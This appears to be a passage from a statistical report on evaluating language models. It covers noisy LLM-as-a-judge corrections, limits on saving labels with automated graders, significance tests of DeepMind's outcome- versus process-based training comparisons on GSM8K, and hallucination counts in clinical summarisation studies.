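Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove two results for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction unless the grader is perfect, and with the best λ, no other method is more precise. In their simulations, people had labelled 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 outputs. The correction had the larger bias, especially with 20 labels. When graders were right 60% of the time, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned prediction-powered inference.

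They found the same order on real votes between pairs of chatbots, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 percentage points wide for the tuned method, 35–44 for the basic one and 76–96 for the correction. The correction's intervals always contained the true answer, which is unsurprising because an interval of 96 points contains almost every possible answer.

Lee and colleagues defend the correction on other grounds. Prediction-powered inference goes wrong if the labelled outputs have a different error rate from the rest, as they would if a team reused an old answer key. The bias is

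(1 − Se + f) × (error rate in the labelled outputs − true error rate)

With the grader above and a labelled set in which half of the outputs are faulty, this comes to 6.4 points, so a true rate of 1% would be estimated as 7.4%. The correction would still give 1% on average if the grader has the same Se and f in both sets. So the choice depends on where the labels come from. For a fresh random sample, the tuned method is clearly better. If the team over-sampled errors and knows the sampling probabilities, it can reweight the labels and still use prediction-powered inference.

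Almost none of this evidence concerns rare errors. The lowest true rate in the simulations by Chen and colleagues is 10%. Lee and colleagues tested rates from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and their intervals for the correction performed well at 5%. But they assumed 100 labelled faulty outputs and 100 labelled outputs without faults. At a true rate of 5%, people would have to read about 2,000 random outputs to find 100 faulty ones, and at 1% about 10,000. The credit-card data tests prediction-powered inference at a rate of 0.16%, and the method's intervals did no better there than those from random sampling without a model.

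Teams already use the correction at such rates. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tests chatbots for authoritarian tendencies by having a language model grade their replies to 1,000 realistic political prompts. It reports corrected rates of 1.0% and 1.9% for two Russian models, with intervals of 0.3–2.3% and 0.7–3.9% that rightly allow for uncertainty about the grader. Nobody knows the true rates, so we can't tell from these results whether the intervals are wide enough.

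### At most twice the data

Better statistics won't get around a weak grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the best possible saving depends only on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited automated grades, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. They then prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this number can't exceed two.

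If a grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of its flags must be wrong. The grader in the example is right on 97% of outputs, while the model is right on 99%. The grader's ρ² is 0.20, so each human label used with it is worth 1.25 human labels without it.

The limit assumes that the human labels are correct, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It applies to yes/no grades, and a somewhat weaker version applies to graded scores. It doesn't cover stratified sampling, with which the same grader could make each label worth four in the table above. A grader much better than the model it grades can also save more labels. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones.

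The correction has a stricter requirement. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, when the true error rate is 1%, a grader that is equally good at recognising faulty and clean outputs must be right about 99% of the time before the corrected estimate is better than one from the human labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough at any true error rate, although one was on an easier benchmark.

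### What people still have to label

Every method here treats the human label as the truth, so the team first has to decide what counts as an error, such as whether to count a blank step or a garbled sentence. A language model can then apply that rule to thousands of solutions, but people have to label enough borderline cases to check that the model applies it correctly. If the team changes the rule, it has to measure Se and f again.

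People also have to label outputs from each system in a comparison, because the grader's mistakes can differ between systems.

Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example of what can happen without such labels. Suppose a grader answers yes/no questions and uses its own answers as the key. If every model being compared correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some it gets wrong, the best model disagrees with the key most often and the ranking is reversed. Even a grader that agrees with the human labels on 99% of each system's outputs can misstate each error rate by a percentage point in either direction, so it can reverse any true difference smaller than two points. Four of DeepMind's ten models have trace error rates within 0.4 points of each other, close enough that such a grader could rank them in the wrong order.

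DeepMind's process-supervised reward model (PRM) would be a poor choice for marking suspicious solutions, even though the team trained it on human labels of wrong steps. For the SFT model with PRM selection, it had already helped choose each final solution from 96 candidates, so the remaining faulty solutions are mostly ones it scored highly. It would mark few of these, but many of the errors from the majority-vote systems. A team would need a different grader, and enough human labels on unmarked solutions from every system to see what that grader misses.

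## Which reported differences between training methods hold up?

DeepMind's team compared ten models using 200 human-rated solutions from each. These samples were large enough to show that trace error falls when a reward model selects among a model's solutions, but too small to rank the six best models. The comparisons between outcome-based and process-based training depend on how one treats solutions that only one rater flagged.

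### The DeepMind comparisons under three counting rules

Uesato and colleagues reported few significance tests, so the p-values below were calculated for this report from their published percentages, converted to whole solutions out of 200. For the rule that counts a solution only if both raters flagged it, and the rule that counts it if either did, the p-values come from *Fisher's exact test*. This test keeps the total number of flagged solutions fixed and calculates how often dividing them at random between the two models would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. For the average of the two ratings, each solution scores 1 if both raters flagged it, ½ if one did and 0 if neither did, and a z-test compares the models' mean scores.

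| Comparison (published trace error) | Both raters flag | Average of two ratings | Either rater flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL v SFT, majority vote (19.8% and 11.4%) | 16 v 10, p = 0.31 | p = 0.004 | 63 v 36, p = 0.003 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL v SFT, ORM (12.4% and 4.4%) | 4 v 1, p = 0.37 | p < 0.001 | 46 v 17, p < 0.001 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL v few-shot + ORM-RL, ORM (12.4% and 5.5%) | 4 v 5, p = 1 | p = 0.002 | 46 v 17, p < 0.001 |
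| SFT, majority vote v ORM (11.4% and 4.4%) | 10 v 1, p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | 36 v 17, p = 0.008 |
| SFT + ORM-RL v SFT + PRM-RL (3.4% and 3.8%) | 0 v 1, p = 1 | p = 0.8 | 14 v 14, p = 1 |

The first two rows compare the most outcome-based training with imitation of human-written solutions. Outcome-based training looks clearly worse if disputed flags count. A cruder test, which treats each average as a single judgement per solution, gives p = 0.02 for this first row. If disputed flags don't count, the evidence is weak (p = 0.31), but outcome-based training could still be much worse. With 16 flagged solutions against 10, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

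The difference between RL on final answers and RL on a learned reward is less reliable, because the order reverses when only flags that raters agreed on count. The raters disagreed about 42 solutions from the model trained on final answers and 12 from the model trained on a learned reward, and these disagreements account for the whole published difference. One rater may have caught subtle errors. Uesato and colleagues don't report how they assigned solutions to raters, so a strict rater may also have happened to read many of the solutions from the model trained on final answers.

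An expert could settle this by reading the disputed solutions. If the expert upheld the same share of disputed flags for both models, that share would have to reach roughly 40% for the difference to be significant. The same threshold applies to the 19.8% and 11.4% models. The latent-class fit to DeepMind's table suggests that the expert would uphold about three quarters of the disputed flags for the 12.4% model and fewer than half for the 5.5% model. If so, the difference is real, but the fit assumes that the raters made their mistakes independently.

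The benefit of choosing solutions with a reward model doesn't depend on the counting rule. The table lists three of the models with both a majority vote and an ORM. With the ORM, shared flags fell from 16 to 4, from 10 to 1 and from 9 to 1, and each fall is significant on its own. Across the three models, they fell from 35 in 600 solutions to 6 in 600, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. The reward model may leave behind errors that people find harder to see, so the true reduction could be smaller than measured. But the number of solutions flagged by at least one rater also fell, from 138 to 77.

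The comparison between the model trained against an ORM and the one trained against a PRM depends on a single shared flag. With one rating per solution, a study would need about 34,000 solutions from each model to distinguish 3.4% from 3.8% with 80% power. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems.

### Ten models make 45 pairs

If all ten models were equally good, two or three of the 45 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level on average, and the chance of at least one such pair would be roughly 60%. (It would be 90% if the pairs were independent, but each model appears in nine of them.) Someone who picks the most striking pairs from the whole table will therefore probably find a significant difference even if no real one exists.

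The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/45 = 0.0011. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

Holm's method leaves 22 significant pairs when applied to DeepMind's average ratings. Each compares a model from the group with trace error of 11.4% or more to one from the group with 5.5% or less. No difference within either group is significant, including the one between 19.8% and 11.4%, whose p-value of 0.004 is above the threshold of 0.002 for its rank. Counting only shared flags leaves five significant pairs, all involving the 19.8% model.

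Correcting for 45 comparisons is debatable. If Uesato and colleagues had planned to test only three, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.017, and the difference between 19.8% and 11.4% would be significant. A list of planned comparisons, published before anyone saw the ratings, would have shown which number to use. Without one, readers can't know how many comparisons the researchers considered before choosing which to discuss.

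*First, do NOHARM* (2025) used Holm's correction to compare AI systems that give medical advice. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Systems that retrieve medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates, but the differences among them were not significant after the correction. DeepMind's table shows the same pattern, with one large gap between groups and no reliable order among the best performers.

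### Significant differences tend to be too large

The exaggeration that comes with low power could be large here. For the 19.8% and 11.4% models, the standard error of the difference in average ratings is 2.9 percentage points, so only an observed difference of at least 5.7 points is significant. If the true difference were 4 points, about 28% of repetitions of the study would find a significant difference, and the differences they observed would average 7.5 points, nearly twice the true one. If the true difference were 8 points, most repetitions would find a significant difference, and those would overstate it by only about 13% on average.

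No calculation on a single study can distinguish these situations. The 95% interval for the observed difference of 8.4 points runs from 2.7 to 14.1, so a true difference of 4 points fits the data reasonably well. Researchers trying to confirm the result in a second study should plan for a difference closer to 4 points than to 8.4.

Choosing the best of several models also tends to make its error rate look lower than it is. The six models with the lowest trace error average about 4%. If all six were equally good, chance alone would give their measured rates a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The actual standard deviation is 0.8, so the table provides no evidence that any of the six is better than the others. The lowest measured rate among six equally good models would, on average, be 1.3 points below the true rate. The highlighted figure of 3.4% is the lowest of the six, so a fresh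 sample from the same model would probably give a somewhat higher rate.

### Different problems and single training runs

The raters judged each model only on the problems it had solved, but the tests above assume that the solutions are random samples that differ only in which model wrote them. The model with the lowest trace error solved 87.3% of the test problems, and the one with the highest solved 76.5%. The additional problems were probably harder and gave the better model more chances to make a false step. This would make the better models look slightly worse than they are, so it can't explain their advantage.

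One way to avoid the problem is to calculate the share of all test problems that each model answers correctly with sound reasoning. This is 61% (0.765 × 0.802) for outcome-based training with a majority vote and 69% for imitation. The difference is 7.5 points, with an interval from about 2 to 13, so the conclusion is much the same.

A more serious omission is that each method is represented by one trained model. If DeepMind had repeated the training with different random choices, the trace error rates would have varied, and reading more solutions from the same model gives no information about how much. Suppose the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the difference between the 19.8% and 11.4% models would then be

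√(2.9² + 2τ²)

and the difference would stop being significant once τ exceeded about 2.2 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it does. Strictly speaking, the p-values compare two particular models, and extending them to the methods takes an assumption about τ.

The team also ran each kind of reinforcement learning for five rounds and kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems. This selection gives the reinforcement learning models a small unfair advantage in final-answer error over the model trained only by imitation. The selection's effect on trace error is unclear.

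### Where the 14.0% came from

The fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4% is the paper's most quotable result, but it is one of the weakest comparisons. Uesato and colleagues list the 14.0% under PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and cite two earlier papers. The figure probably comes from an appendix to one of them, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 solutions with a correct answer and found seven, or 14%, to be imperfect. But those solutions came from a different Google model, LaMDA 137B, which solved only about 14% of GSM8K problems.

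In the appendix, Wei and colleagues classify only one of the seven as reaching the right answer through incorrect reasoning, although their main text mentions two. The others had what they call minor imperfections, such as a true but irrelevant remark. A few of these would probably have counted as major mistakes under DeepMind's definition, which covers any step that states something incorrect. One solution contained the line "60 - 1/3 = 40", and another had the guests eating the 14 leftover pieces of pie. By that definition, four of the 50 solutions seem to contain an error.

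| What counts as an error | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any imperfection | 7 of 50 | 14% | 7–26% |
| A false statement, on a fresh reading | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3–19% |
| Incorrect reasoning, according to the appendix | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4–10% |

Only the first definition gives a baseline clearly above 3.4%. The researchers read the baseline solutions themselves, whereas DeepMind used recruited raters. The two figures also differ in the model, the problems and the definition of an error, so the drop between them doesn't measure the effect of training.

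### Which of the paper's conclusions survive

The claim that outcome-based training and imitation give similar final-answer error holds up, if "similar" means within about five percentage points. Without a reward model, outcome-based training had 1.2 points more error than imitation (interval −2.0 to 4.4), and with one it had 1.8 points more (−1.0 to 4.6). These figures use all 1,319 problems and don't depend on raters.

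The evidence partly supports the claim that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. Reward models clearly help. The evidence that they do so by learning to recognise good steps comes from a separate check on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. An ORM trained only on whether final answers were correct agreed with human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it may be specific to mathematics.

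"Requires" is too strong, though. Uesato and colleagues write that all their models trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best, but their table includes one with 3.7%. That model started from imitation and used an ORM to choose its solutions, so it fits the broader claim because it benefited from human-written steps and a reward model. But then the only example of purely outcome-based training is few-shot training on final answers, so the evidence for the claim is one trained model with two ways of choosing its solutions.

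Adding final-answer RL to imitation raised trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%. The paper notes that this rise was not significant, but still cites it as support for the view that outcome-based training finds correct answers for incorrect reasons. The rise is not evidence for that view. Its p-value is about 0.8, and when only flags shared by raters count, the rate falls from 4.8% to 4.6%.

### A later comparison on the same problems

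Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a much smaller model on GSM8K with different rewards. The version rewarded for each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution solved 63.7% of the test problems, and the version rewarded only for the final answer solved 53.8%. With 1,319 problems, the interval for this ten-point difference is 6 to 14 points, so the difference between these two trained models is real.

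The results on reasoning are less clear. According to the abstract, process rewards led to more valid steps than outcome rewards. But on the 45 questions that Palandye and colleagues examined more closely, 10 of the process-trained model's solutions (22%) had valid reasoning, compared with 18 (40%) for the outcome-trained model. Fisher's test gives p = 0.11, so the data support neither the claim in the abstract nor its opposite. A model trained with a reward that gave 90% of its weight to steps and 10% to the final answer had valid reasoning in 27 of 45 solutions. This is significantly more than the process-only model (p < 0.001), but this comparison also used only one trained model of each kind.

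Repeating DeepMind's comparison on stronger models would take many more solutions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models it covers almost never reached a correct answer with invalid reasoning or a wrong answer with valid reasoning. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made that assessment. If trace errors have become that rare on such problems, 200 solutions would probably contain at most one.

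### Invented facts in medical summaries

In newer comparisons of medical summaries, people counted the errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting a language model to summarise a hospital stay for the patient. A *hallucination* is a statement that the hospital's notes contradict or don't support, or one that is medically wrong. The methods were prompting, training the model to imitate clinicians' summaries (SFT), and preference training, in which the model revised its own drafts after an automatic detector had marked suspicious passages, then learned to prefer the revised drafts to the originals. Two clinicians independently marked the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary, and the team then settled their disagreements. The published quality scores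 are consistent with a sample of 20 summaries per method.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts rather than training methods, but the statistical problem is the same. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of doctors' consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

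The table applies the exact coin-flip test to each pair of error counts, which assumes that both methods wrote equally many summaries.

| Comparison | Errors | Change and 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seethakantha and colleagues: prompt to self-revision | 29 to 22 | 24% fewer (59% fewer to 37% more) | 0.40 |
| Prompt to preference training | 29 to 15 | 48% fewer (0–74% fewer) | 0.049 |
| Prompt to SFT | 29 to 57 | 2.0 times as many (1.2–3.2) | 0.003 |
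| SFT to preference training | 57 to 15 | 74% fewer (53–86% fewer) | < 0.001 |
| Asgari and colleagues: major hallucinations, new prompt | 4 to 1 | 75% fewer (99% fewer to 2.5 times as many) | 0.38 |
| Major hallucinations, added fact-extraction step | 4 to 25 | 6 times as many (2.2–25) | < 0.001 |
| Major omissions, series of prompt revisions | 61 to 0 | at least 94% fewer | < 0.001 |

These intervals assume that errors occur independently, which is optimistic because one badly misread record can produce several. The difference between SFT and preference training would hold even if this clustering multiplied the variance by six, at least for the two models that the clinicians compared. The increase from prompting to SFT would hold up to a factor of about 2.4, so it is probably real too. A likely reason for the increase is that clinicians drew on more than the hospital notes when they wrote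 their summaries, so a model that imitated them learned to add details it had no source for.

The 48% reduction that Seethakantha and colleagues highlight is much less secure. Its p-value is just below 0.05 before any allowance for clustering, and they reported the better of their versions. In two smaller models, one clinician counted 26 and 15 hallucinations with a prompt and 13 each after preference training. Neither change is significant alone. Across all three models, hallucinations fell from 70 to 41 (p = 0.008), which is better evidence that preference training helps but suggests a reduction nearer 40%.

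The type of error matters for safety. In the main model, statements with no support in the notes fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. These counts are too small to show that preference training has no effect on contradictions, but they provide no evidence that it reduces them.

The most convincing result from Asgari and colleagues is the elimination of major omissions. If the 61 omissions were spread over at least six of the 25 notes, and each of those notes improved, even a test that counts whole notes would give p = 0.03. To fit into five notes, they would have to average more than 12 per note. Still, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. The reduction is real, but the team's claim to have eliminated major omissions applies only to these 25 notes.

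Asgari and colleagues present the fall in major hallucinations from four to one as a 75% reduction, but the new prompt could just as well have made no difference. The 18 experiments form 153 possible pairs, and many of these would differ by three errors by chance.

They also conclude that their best prompts achieved lower error rates than human note-takers. As with DeepMind's 14.0%, the main baseline came from another study, which had counted one error and four omissions per human-written note. When their own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. Baselines from other studies are especially risky in this field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the rate that Asgari and colleagues report, which is a percentage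 of sentences rather than notes. Their 191 hallucinated sentences came from 450 notes, so up to 42% of notes could have contained one.

### Percentages without counts

AI companies sometimes publish human-rated comparisons that outsiders can't test. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations. They found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms (n = 677), 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide (n = 630), and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on AI (n = 507). The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI gives no count of undesired responses for either model.

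Without those counts, the strength of the evidence is unclear. If half of the 677 responses came from each model, a fall from 5% to 3% would mean about 17 undesired responses against 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. A fall from 40% to 24% would be very strong evidence. With the same split, the 39% reduction would be statistically significant if more than about 11% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired. That is quite likely, since OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations.

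Even a very large study can leave a rare outcome unresolved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed records from some of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, both significant differences. These errors were common. Judging from the published figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not significant. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 24,000 patients per group, more than the study would have had even if every patient had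 answered the call.
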